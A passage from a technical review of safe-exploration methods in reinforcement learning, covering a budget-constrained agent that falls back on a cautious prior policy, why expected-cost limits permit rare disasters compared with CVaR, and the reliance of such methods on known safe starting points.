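Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a single cautious policy known to be safe. Before each action, their agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If the total would reach the budget, the agent follows the cautious policy instead. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, it may take an action with an estimated further cost of 5 but not one with 7. They prove that the agent stays within the budget in every episode with high probability, and they also bound its total regret over learning.

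The budget limits expected cost, so it does not rule out rare disasters. A policy with a 1 percent chance of a cost of 900 has an expected cost of 9 and satisfies a budget of 10. Limiting the CVaR of the cost would be stricter, since this policy's average cost over the worst 10 percent of outcomes is 90.

All three methods need some safe starting point, such as a known policy or a set of safe states. Bastankhah and colleagues made an SGCRL agent avoid one room by setting its representation to the opposite of the goal's, but this also required knowing in advance which room to avoid. ActSafe guarantees a nearly optimal policy only among those it can reach by expanding its safe set step by step. If the best policy lies beyond a region the agent cannot prove safe, the agent will never find it.
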